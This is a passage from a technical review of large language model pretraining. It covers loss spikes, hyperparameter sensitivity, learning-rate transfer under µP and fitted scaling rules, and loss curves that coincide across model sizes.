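*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, all active for every token. It trained on about 12 trillion tokens with the same peak learning rate as the 32-billion *K2-Horizon* model. Its learning rate fell gradually, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 52% of the 32-billion model's spikes. This supports the team's suspicion about constant learning rates, although the two models also differed in size, data and normalisation. The team trained through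 narrow spikes and rolled back training only for wide ones, because some wide spikes had harmed performance on other tasks.

Some larger models have had far fewer spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) reports a single isolated spike in the pretraining of a 196-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 17 trillion tokens. In early experiments, the loss had spiked sharply and never recovered. The developers traced these spikes to one calculation in the Muon optimiser, which they had been running in bfloat16. They switched it to float16, which also uses 16 bits but rounds less coarsely, and the spikes didn't return.

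Other problems can occur even when the loss curve is smooth. In the last layers of the same model, the outputs of one or two experts grew enormously while the rest stayed normal, and the training loss hardly changed. The team found the problem by comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median. Capping the experts' internal activations fixed it, while limiting their weights only delayed the growth.

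*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports no spikes in the full training run of a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The team also ran a stress test based on the method of Wortsman and colleagues, training moderately sized models at a constant learning rate four times the best one. Their previous architecture spiked frequently, but the new one, combined with the Muon optimizer, remained stable. Part of the improvement came from a gate that controls how each layer reads the model's internal state.

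Other teams had to intervene during training. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), most spikes came from low precision and unusually large activations. The team capped the activations partway through and never needed to roll back or reduce the learning rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in training trillion-parameter mixtures of experts. Rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. The developers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They capped activations and, after a spike, combined a short rollback with a temporary change to the routing. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the team training a 300-billion-parameter mixture of experts skipped the update whenever a spike occurred and mixed that batch's data into later batches. They concluded that spikes are hard to eliminate completely.

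The spike counts in the 2026 reports aren't directly comparable across model sizes, because the teams counted in different ways. The reports describe no spikes at 125 billion parameters, one at 196 billion, dozens at 375 billion, and recurring trouble in the trillion-parameter range. But StepFun's single spike is the one visible on a plot of the loss, while the *K2-Horizon* detector found more than 400 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Some spikes also have nothing to do with size. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two at the very start of a run to repetitive data, such as a passage made up entirely of one repeated token.

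### Why larger models can be easier to tune

Lourie and colleagues found that good hyperparameter settings became more common as models grew, the opposite of what we would expect if size made training more fragile in general. They trained models with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes, warmup lengths and other hyperparameters, using 32 tokens per parameter at every size. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding such a setting, a random search would need 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

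This sensitivity can mislead people who experiment only with small models. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Trying that many settings is practical at small sizes, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Part of the rise from 7.9% to 28.1% may come from the fixed threshold of 0.1 bits per character, which is about 0.28 in the loss if a token averages four characters. The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted gives a reducible loss of about 4.6 for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. This suggests that the threshold was about 6% of the reducible loss for the smaller model and 21% for the larger one, though these figures are rough because they fitted the law to different data.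 The threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, because Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the number of independent directions in hyperparameter space that affect the loss near its best value fell to about one as models grew.

Their result can be true alongside the rising sensitivity that Wortsman and colleagues measured. Suppose that two models try the same five learning rates, from low to high, with these invented results:

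| Model | Loss above the best, at each learning rate | Within 0.1 of the best | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 0.24 |
| Larger | 0.05, 0, 0.05, 3, 3 | 3 of 5 | 1.22 |

The larger model has more good settings, but its bad ones are much worse. Lourie's measure counts only the good settings, so it doesn't reflect how badly the others fail. Wortsman's measure averages the gaps between each run's loss and the best loss, so a few diverged runs can dominate it.

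The studies also tested different ranges of learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues usually measured sensitivity between 0.0003 and 0.3, and even 0.0003 is twice the peak rate of the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model. The best rate tends to fall as models grow, so more of that range is too high for larger models. Lourie and colleagues went down to 0.00001, well below the best rate. They also varied many settings at once, and their largest models had only 268 million parameters.

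Architecture affects both results. QK-layernorm greatly reduced Wortsman's sensitivity scores, but the scores still rose with model size. Most of Lourie's models normalised the input to each layer's calculations, as is now usual. In models that normalised after each calculation instead, tuning became only slightly easier with size, and many settings still ended at a clearly worse loss.

Together, the two findings mean that copying a learning rate from a much smaller model is risky, but searching a range that suits the larger model may take fewer attempts. Neither group counted spikes, so their results don't show how often spikes will occur in a well-tuned run of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

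## Adjusting learning rates and initialisation as models grow

A learning rate tuned on a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one, because a single update changes a wide layer's output more. The effect is regular enough to calculate, so developers can tune a small model and convert its settings for a large one. They disagree about the right conversion, and about whether to derive it from theory or fit it to experiments.

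### How one update changes a wide layer

The width n of a network is the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. In the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model it is 5,120. Each output of a hidden layer is a weighted sum of n inputs:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a neuron multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and each input has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum is only about √n times as large as a typical term. Starting weights of about 1/√n therefore give an output of about 1 at any width.

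Updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for each weight is the error signal at the output multiplied by that weight's input, so the changes line up with the inputs and all n terms push the output in the same direction. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so every weight moves by about η, the learning rate. The output then changes by about ηn:

| Width | Change in output at a learning rate of 0.001 | Learning rate that keeps the change at 0.26 |
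|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.00025 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.00006 |

To keep the change the same at every width n, the learning rate for hidden layers must shrink in proportion to 1/n. The learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, can stay the same. Each token looks up its own list, so there is no sum over n terms.

### Three kinds of infinite network

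Theorists study what happens to a network as its width goes to infinity. The result depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. If the learning rates shrink too slowly as width increases, the network's outputs grow without bound.

If the steps shrink enough to prevent this, the network may still learn only in a very limited way. Suppose the final layer takes in n features and its weights are about 1/√n in size. Each feature then only has to move by 1/√n to change the network's output by 1, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 features, that is a change of 0.01 in each. As n goes to infinity, the features freeze and training only finds a good way to combine them, which is called the lazy regime. Lavie and colleagues note that real networks often operate far from this regime, and that adapting the features can greatly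 reduce the data a network needs.

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed a third option, maximal update parameterisation (µP). It makes the final weights smaller, at about 1/n. The features must then move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so they keep learning at any width. Lavie and colleagues give a version of the rules for AdamW. Here they convert invented settings from a width of 512 to a width of 4,096, which is eight times wider:

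| Setting | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embedding layer | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay, hidden layers | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Variance of starting weights, hidden layers | 0.002 | 0.00025 |
| Multiplier on the final layer's output | 1 | 1/8 |

For the hidden layers, the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.0004 at both widths, so the weights' old values decay at the same rate. The rules also reduce epsilon, the small constant in Adam's denominator, which Wortsman and colleagues found was too large for the tiny gradients of their biggest model.

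### What mathematicians have proved

µP is attractive because, once its rules have been applied, the best learning rate for a small model is also the best for a large one. This property is called learning rate transfer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof of it for networks with many layers. In that proof, transfer means that the best learning rate approaches a fixed number above zero as width grows. A limit of zero would not help in choosing how to train.

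The proof covers linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate, with a term for each power up to the number of trained layers, L. Under µP, the terms with η², η³ and so on vanish as the network widens. The output is then a straight line in η and the squared error a parabola, so there is one best learning rate. For a single training example with d input numbers, it is

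η = d / (L × squared length of the input)

If the squared length equals d and there are four trained layers, this gives 0.25. At finite width n, the best learning rate typically differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the difference is about a quarter as large in a network 16 times wider. Hayou also proved that the best rate transfers across widths after any fixed number of steps. Without µP's smaller final-layer weights, the best rate after one step goes to zero as width grows.

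This setup is still very different from a language model, because the network has no nonlinear steps, its first and last layers stay fixed, and it trains by full-batch gradient descent on squared error. The best learning rate could also approach its limit too slowly to be of practical use. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) examines whether the best rate converges quickly compared with the loss, and finds that µP doesn't guarantee this in neural networks. The paper suggests that transfer often works in practice because a limited number of components produce most of the fall in loss and so largely determine the best rate.

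Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trained layer, where training gets longer as the network gets wider. They measure the extra loss from using the small model's best learning rate in the infinitely wide model. If the number of training steps grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width, this extra loss becomes negligible relative to the difference between the two models' best losses. They also construct a case in which the best learning rate converges but the extra loss shrinks only as fast as that difference.

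For the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, √n is about 72, and pretraining took 1.1 million steps. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect transfer in runs of that length, though transfer could still work because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Why standard networks train at "unstable" learning rates

Many developers don't use µP. Under standard parameterisation, the final layer's weights start at about 1/√n, where n is the network's width, and the whole network has one learning rate, η. For plain gradient descent, theory seemed to leave such networks no good choice of η. One step changes the logits by about ηn but the hidden features by only about η√n, because the error signal reaches the features through the small final weights. If η shrinks as 1/n, the logits stay bounded, but the features barely change in very wide networks. If η shrinks more slowly,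 the logits grow without limit as width increases.

Yet standard networks train well and learn features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rates for these networks often fall only as about 1/√n, where n is the width. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would then reduce the best learning rate about fourfold, compared with sixteenfold under the theory.

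They attribute this to the loss function. With squared error, the error signal is the output minus the target, so a larger output produces a larger update, which can make the output even larger. With cross-entropy, the signal for each token is its predicted probability minus 1 if it is the correct token, or minus 0 otherwise. This stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become, so the logits can grow without destabilising the layers below.

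They proved this for gradient descent over a fixed number of steps, in networks with at least two hidden layers. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/nᵃ, there are three cases under cross-entropy:

- When a is 1 or more, everything stays bounded, but the features freeze.
- When a is at least ½ but below 1, the logits grow as n^(1 − a) while the hidden activations and gradients stay bounded. They call this controlled divergence.
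- When a is below ½, the hidden activations blow up too.

At a = ½, the hidden layers after the first learn at the same rate at every width. With squared error there is no middle case, and any a below 1 leads to a blow-up. The largest stable learning rate closely matched these predictions in experiments with gradient descent on noisy batches, both in simple networks up to 16,384 wide and in language models.

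Haas and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that networks recover from an early blow-up through a catapult, but the learning rate still had to fall as 1/n in a simple two-layer network with standard parameterisation. The second was that updates stop lining up with their inputs as training goes on. In a transformer trained with AdamW, this alignment weakened over about 2,000 batches, but by about the same amount at every width.

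The explanation is less complete for AdamW, where the counting argument gives 1/n for hidden layers. The best learning rates for language models still fell as roughly 1/√n, but they moved towards 1/n when the researchers removed the trainable scales from the normalisation layers. The researchers suggest that these scales and the embeddings learn too slowly at a rate chosen for the hidden layers, so a single learning rate is a compromise.

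The theory also assumes enough numerical precision. A learning rate that is stable in theory can still fail on real hardware, as in the divergences late in bfloat16 training that Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues studied.

### Disputes over alignment, depth and training length

The 1/n rule depends on all the terms of an update adding up. If the terms were unrelated to the inputs, their sum would grow only as √n, and the learning rate could fall more slowly, as 1/√n. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) found that the terms partly add up in a transformer that keeps its weights and activations at fixed lengths. Assuming this partial alignment, they derived a rule of 1/n^0.75. For a network eight times wider, this rule cuts the learning rate to 21% of its original value, compared with 12.5% under µP. In their tests, which used 12 layers and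 about 21 billion tokens, the new rule transferred somewhat better than µP.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Haas and colleagues' measurements, since the architectures differ. They also argue that some earlier studies measured the alignment of the starting weights and the updates together, which can hide what the updates are doing.

Contributions also add up across layers. If the corrections from L layers are unrelated, their sum grows as √L, and multiplying each by 1/√L keeps the sum steady. If they all point the same way, the multiplier has to be 1/L. According to Shigida and colleagues, one research group prefers 1/√L because it lets different layers learn different features, another saw transfer only with 1/L, and a third saw it with both. It seems undisputed that transfer works with 1/L, although the layers may then be less diverse.

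Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, instead derive a rule for lowering the learning rate as depth increases. The learning rate falls as depth to the power −1.5, counting two units of depth for each transformer block, so doubling the depth would cut it to about 35% of its previous value. Their experiments on transformers and two kinds of image network support the exponent, but the derivation considers only the first gradient descent step from random weights. It also uses its own scaling of the starting weights, so developers can't simply add this rule to a recipe that already divides each layer's correction by L.

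Longer training requires a lower learning rate even if the model stays the same size, and the usual rules for adjusting the learning rate to a model's width don't cover this. Shigida and colleagues found that the best rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −1/3, so training on eight times as many tokens would halve it. This is in line with earlier results for ordinary transformers.

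Weight decay also matters more in long runs. Atli Kosson and others argue that µP's assumptions about alignment fail during training, and that weight decay is the main thing that keeps learning rates transferable. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. But those runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too short for weight decay to have its full effect, so they can't settle the question.

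### Transfer in architectures outside the theory

Seo and colleagues studied models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Some operations in these layers violate the conditions of µP's underlying theory. Even so, the original µP rules worked in all seven architectures they compared. For three of them, the best learning rates in the grid were:

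| Architecture | Parameterisation | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | standard | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| State-space | standard | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Alternating state-space and combined layers | standard | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| All three | µP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The µP learning rates look large because the rules divide them by the width for hidden layers. Neighbouring rates in the grid differed by a factor of about three, so a small shift in the best rate could have gone unnoticed.

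µP worked in these models even though it failed its standard check, which measures whether activations keep the same size as width grows. Rules derived specifically for state-space layers transferred less well than plain µP and gave a loss 5% to 8% higher in longer runs. Seo and colleagues attribute plain µP's success to Adam, which already evens out update sizes across different kinds of layer. Their larger tests reached 1.24 billion parameters, but most of the evidence comes from small models and short runs.

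Each token uses only some of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unclear whether the learning rate should depend on total or active parameters. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team trained six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two active per token. The best learning rate stayed between about 0.003 and 0.01 with no clear trend, and it was 0.0075 both for the model without experts and for the one with the most. This supports basing the learning rate on active parameters, but it is weak evidence that the total number of experts doesn't matter, because the batch size and training length also varied.

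### Fitting the learning rate to small runs

Instead of deriving a rule, developers can find the best learning rate at several small sizes, draw a curve through the results and extend it. In the *K2-Horizon* sweeps, which kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the best rate fell roughly as

η ∝ 1/√N

where N is the number of active parameters, leaving out the embedding and output layers. At a fixed depth, N grows roughly as the square of the width, so this is close to the 1/n that the counting argument gives for Adam. Starting from the smallest model's learning rate, the rule gives:

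| Model | Active parameters, billions | Learning rate from the rule | Learning rate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.881 | starting point | 0.00080 |
| 3.7 billion | 3.775 | 0.00039 | 0.00040 |
| 7 billion | 6.946 | 0.00028 | 0.00030 |
| 32 billion | 32.213 | 0.00013 | 0.00015 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 4.665 | 0.00035 | 0.00040 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts | 23.590 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |

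For the largest model, counting all 376 billion parameters would have given a learning rate of about 0.00004, less than a third of the rate the team used. The rates in the table closely match the rule because the team used the rule to choose them, so the match isn't independent evidence for it. They couldn't try a range of learning rates at full size to see whether another would have worked better.

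Other recent projects work in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts both the peak learning rate and the weight decay from active parameters, training tokens and batch size, and its base model reached the predicted performance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that a fitted rule for the learning rate was enough. Scaling the weight decay or output multiplier as well changed the compute needed to reach a given loss by at most about 3%.

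Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared a fitted rule directly with µP. They fitted theory-free curves to mixtures of experts with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found

η ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35

where D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters would cut the learning rate by 40%, and ten times as much data would cut it by 55%. For µP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and converted its settings, with added rules for depth, weight decay and longer training.

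They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, once with the fitted rule and once with µP, using 500 billion tokens per run. The fitted rule gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. After a final training stage with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rule and 42.2% with µP. On a similar benchmark in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

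Giving the embeddings, hidden layers and other parts of the network their own learning rates brought almost no improvement. Under standard parameterisation, attention logits grew with width only when queries and keys were not normalised. Modern architectures may therefore already prevent some of the problems that µP was designed to solve.

This is serious evidence against using µP as a default for large runs, but the experiment tested several rules together. The 4-billion-parameter model was wider than the tuned model but had the same depth, so the depth rule can't explain its lower scores, though the rule for extending training to 500 billion tokens might. The two methods also relied on different searches, and all the models were mixtures of experts.

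The fitted rules don't fully agree. If data grows in proportion to model size, the exponents for model size and data from Zhou, Xing and colleagues add up to −0.57, close to the −0.5 in *K2-Horizon*. But the K2 Team trained its 3.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on the same amount of data and cut the learning rate by 62% between them, while Zhou's exponents would give a cut of only 38%. A rule that combines the effects of size and data can give the wrong learning rate when developers change one without the other.

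### From an infinite network to a finite one

Researchers can use an infinite-width limit to work out how a setting should change with model size, but not what its value should be for a particular model and dataset. They still have to tune a finite model that is wide enough for the limit to apply. Lavie and colleagues put the practical minimum at a width of about 500. They also say the small model should train on the same data as the large one. If a 10-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion tokens, training a 100-million-parameter model on the same text uses 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual compute-optimal ratio.

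The limit predicts which learning rates are too high more reliably than it predicts which is best. Haas and colleagues could predict how the largest stable rate changes with width, and that maximum often determined the best rate too. But they say that the best rate can't be predicted with certainty if any part of training still depends on width. Wider networks also didn't consistently reach a lower loss in their experiments with squared error and standard parameterisation, even though the best rate followed the predicted rule.

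Real models get deeper and train for longer as they get wider, and they use finite precision. A proof that holds the depth and number of steps fixed can't rule out a loss spike hundreds of thousands of steps into a run. For a large model, it seems sensible to use theory to choose the form of the rule, then test it at several sizes while scaling width, depth and data together, as in the real run. Developers can also spot poor settings before training ends by checking whether the loss curves of those models coincide after rescaling.

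## Loss curves that coincide across model sizes

The loss curves of small and large models can be almost identical after a simple rescaling. The rescaling divides training time by the length of the run, so that it goes from 0 to 1, and divides the reducible loss at each point by its final value. Researchers call it loss-curve collapse when the rescaled curves of different-sized models lie on top of one another. This is a stronger regularity than a scaling law for the final loss, because it covers the whole run. Developers can also compare a large run with the shared curve while the run is still in progress.

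### Why the curves should coincide

Collapse follows from the scaling law in the first section if model size and data grow together in the right way. At a constant learning rate, a model that has completed a fraction x of its run is in much the same position as one that has finished a shorter run on xD tokens. Its reducible loss is therefore

A/N^a + B/(xD)^b

Let d be the data term at the end of the run, B/D^b, and let r be the size term divided by d. The size term is then rd, and the data term at any earlier point is d × x^(−b). Dividing by the final reducible loss gives

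(rd + d × x^(−b)) / (rd + d) = (r + x^(−b)) / (r + 1)

The d cancels, so the rescaled curve depends on the model's size only through r, and any two models with the same r have the same rescaled curve.

Compute-optimal training keeps r the same. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more data are equally useful, so a times the size term equals b times the data term, and r = b/a. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, this is about 1.05 at every size. Their formula gives these losses for a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 22.7 billion tokens, and one with 100 billion, trained on 1.81 trillion:

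| Share of training completed | Loss, 1 billion | Loss, 100 billion | Reducible loss ÷ its final value, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.96 | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| 25% | 2.74 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2.61 | 1.98 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 2.51 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

In the second half of training, the smaller model's loss falls by 0.10 and the larger model's by 0.02. At the halfway point, however, each model's reducible loss is 14% above its final value.

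The curves would also coincide if both models trained on ten times as much data. Both data terms would shrink by the same factor, so the two values of r would still match, and the models would share a flatter curve. Collapse is therefore evidence that developers scaled size and data consistently, but it doesn't show that they chose the compute-optimal balance.

### Smaller differences than between seeds

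Qiu, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) with transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters. The models predicted the next pixel in small greyscale images or the next character in records of chess games. At a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves of different-sized models differed by about as much as the losses of repeated runs with different seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the paper found what it calls supercollapse, in which the differences between sizes became smaller than those between seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

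Rescaled curves from models of different sizes can match more closely than curves from the same model trained with different seeds, because each rescaled curve is divided by that run's own final loss, while the seed comparison uses the reducible losses as they are. Suppose an unlucky seed leaves a run's reducible loss 2% above average at one point late in training and 1.5% above average at the end. The deviation at that earlier point is 2% in the seed comparison but only about 0.5% in the rescaled curve. A falling learning rate strengthens the effect because the last steps add little new noise. Qiu and colleagues point out that the closer match would disappear if they divided by the average final loss instead.

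Supercollapse is therefore a very sensitive test of a loss curve's shape. It doesn't mean that a large model resembles a small one more closely than it resembles a rerun of itself.

The two-term formula describes runs with a constant learning rate, and a falling rate bends the curve downwards near the end. To explain why the curves still coincide, Qiu and colleagues use the result from the river-valley example that gradient noise of variance s² adds about ηs²/4 to the loss. They measured this variance, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, and divided it by the reducible loss. The ratio changed during training but was about the same for every model size at the same point in the run. Changing the learning-rate schedule therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by about the same factor at any given point in the run, so the curves bend together.

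They then used runs at a constant learning rate to predict the loss under other schedules. A single constant of 0.21, close to the theoretical ¼, worked well for all the schedules, model sizes and run lengths they tried on the image data. The explanation is incomplete, because theory suggests that for the kind of loss language models use, the noise should follow the total loss and not just its reducible part. They leave this for future work.

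The rescaled loss curves no longer coincided when the models were scaled poorly. When researchers kept the learning rate the same at every width in a simpler kind of network, instead of using µP, the curves separated even among small models whose final losses were practically identical. Increasing the data slightly too fast with model size had a similar effect in the chess models. A developer could therefore notice a bad scaling rule in small models, before it does much harm to the final loss.

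### How a departure exposed a fault

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, looked for the same pattern in more realistic language models. Their Celerity family has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and width, depth, batch size and weight decay all change with size. They found that three things must match for the curves to coincide: the shape of the learning rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and AdamW's timescale. The timescale is roughly the share of the run that it takes for the influence of old weights to fade:

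timescale = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

In a 610-million-parameter model, training runs with different learning rates, weight decays or batch sizes had loss curves of nearly the same shape whenever their timescales were the same. The curves of Llama 2, an earlier family of models from Meta, do not coincide, because both the timescale and the number of tokens per parameter varied between sizes.

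The Celerity curves helped the team find a fault in their first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model. The smoothed training loss rose suddenly, but only after 90% of the run. When they compared the model's rescaled curve with that of the 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the two had begun to drift apart at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. By testing different batch sizes, they traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The error occurred only when the computers processed the data in pieces of particular sizes. After the team fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the run followed the reference curve closely.

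This method has to work before the final loss is known, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. The same approach can save compute when tuning. They chose the weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 30% of training, and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10%, with almost no reduction in final quality. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one, and it would also be misleading in the river-valley example.

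The fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run is good evidence that collapse can help with monitoring, but it is only one case. A departure from the shared curve also doesn't always mean that something has broken. In Celerity models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models also left the curve late in training. Their loss on the training text improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed close to projections. Developers therefore need to check held-out loss before deciding what a departure means.

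### Image models and the any-time law

*ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the first collapse of loss curves across model sizes in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The Abra models range from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, and their compute-optimal ratio is about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. In runs that stopped at that ratio, the loss curves varied no more between model sizes than between random seeds after the first 15% of training.

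This test covered only the three smallest models, up to 250 million parameters, because the team didn't repeat the larger runs with other seeds. The curves also needed heavy smoothing. In one model, random variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement in reducible loss over 10,000 steps.

Chickering and colleagues infer from the collapse that the models are compute-optimal or nearly so. The derivation above doesn't support that inference, since models trained on a fixed multiple of the optimal amount of data would also share a curve. Their direct comparison of different data ratios is better evidence for the figure of 200. The team left the 60-million-parameter model out of their scaling law as a clear outlier, yet it is one of the three models in the collapse test. Rescaling can hide such an outlier because if a model's reducible loss is 20% too high throughout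 training, dividing by its own final value removes the whole error.

A forecast therefore needs both the shared curve and a scaling law for the final loss. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine them in a formula for the loss at any point in a run:

loss = offset + Φ(x) × (predicted final loss − offset)

Φ(x) is the shared curve, which ends at 1, and the offset takes the place of the floor. They start counting x a few hundred steps into training, because the beginning of a run follows a different pattern. They used mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. Collapse also held in models that handle both text and images, separately for the text loss and the image loss. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active.

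Their largest example is Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. They fitted the shared curve to five much smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints, then predicted the rest. The predictions were off by 0.34% on average and by 0.68% at most, although the large run used about 130 times as much compute. They made these predictions after the run had finished, and the formula for the final loss came from Microsoft. The errors also look smaller as percentages of the total loss. The final prediction was within 0.3%, but under Microsoft's formula most of that model's loss is irreducible, so a 0.3% error would be about 2% of the reducible part.

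Bergsma and colleagues describe collapse as a sign of well-chosen settings, but Bu and colleagues also found it with poor ones. They tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and adjusted each for the length of the run by the same rule. The curves coincided for all four, though most closely for the best one. A developer who sees collapse can therefore conclude that the settings changed consistently with size, but not that they were good at any size.

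The theory behind the any-time law also depends on a condition that could fail. It treats the loss surface as a simple bowl and assumes that the balance between gradient noise and progress stays about the same as models grow. Bu and colleagues say this steady balance is an assumption about the family of models and doesn't follow from the theory. They recommend using models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100, which makes the method less useful to anyone who can do only very small runs.

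### K2-Horizon's four matching curves

The four *K2-Horizon* models with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their rescaled loss curves nearly coincide. The K2 Team presents this as a production-scale test of the approach used for Celerity. The test used far more data than the earlier experiments, and one of the models is a mixture of experts.

The match is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the models didn't meet the conditions Bergsma and colleagues set out. The 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion one. The settings in *K2-Horizon* imply a timescale of about 4% of the run for the smaller model and 10% for the larger.

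The curves may coincide because of how the team rescaled them. They divided the total loss by its final value, without subtracting a floor. The formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters, though they fitted it to different text:

| After 10% of training | 3.7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss ÷ its final value | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Total loss ÷ its final value | 1.018 | 1.019 |

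The reducible losses follow clearly different curves, but the total losses look almost the same. The floor makes up most of each total loss, and because all the models saw the same amount of data, their losses fall by about the same amount. So we would expect similar curves here even if the models had different values of r.

The 7-billion-parameter model needed far more rollbacks than the other three, so the matching curves don't mean that the four runs were equally stable. The plotted curves leave out the abandoned steps and show only every hundredth remaining step, so most short spikes don't appear.

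### A shared curve that is still falling

Loss curves can collapse onto one another without each run converging on a solution. The curve (r + x^(−b))/(r + 1) is still falling at x = 1. If the two models in the first table trained for twice as long at the same learning rate, their reducible losses would fall by another 11%. A learning rate schedule that ends at zero stops the parameters from moving only by shrinking the steps to zero, so the model may still be far from a minimum.

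Agreement between the curves is least informative at the end, because rescaling sets every curve to 1 there, which forces them close together shortly before that point. Agreement in the first half of the curves is a better test.

The choice of floor affects how well the curves match. Setting it 0.1 too low for the models in the first table changes their halfway values from 1.14 for both to 1.12 and 1.08. Qiu and colleagues found that subtracting the fitted irreducible loss gave the best match, and that values far from it broke the collapse. Bergsma and colleagues got their best match by subtracting nothing. Bu and colleagues choose both the offset and the starting step to make the curves agree as closely as possible. Without these two adjustments, the average error in their 7-billion-parameter forecast rises from 0.16% to 1.06%. Adjusting the curves until they match is reasonable for forecasting,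 but it makes the match weaker evidence. An accurate prediction for a run not used in the fit is more convincing.

Even a perfect match between loss curves gives little direct information about what the models can do. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that the average loss can fall smoothly while the model learns individual tokens in separate steps. The shape of the curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage, so two models could have the same average loss after learning different tokens.

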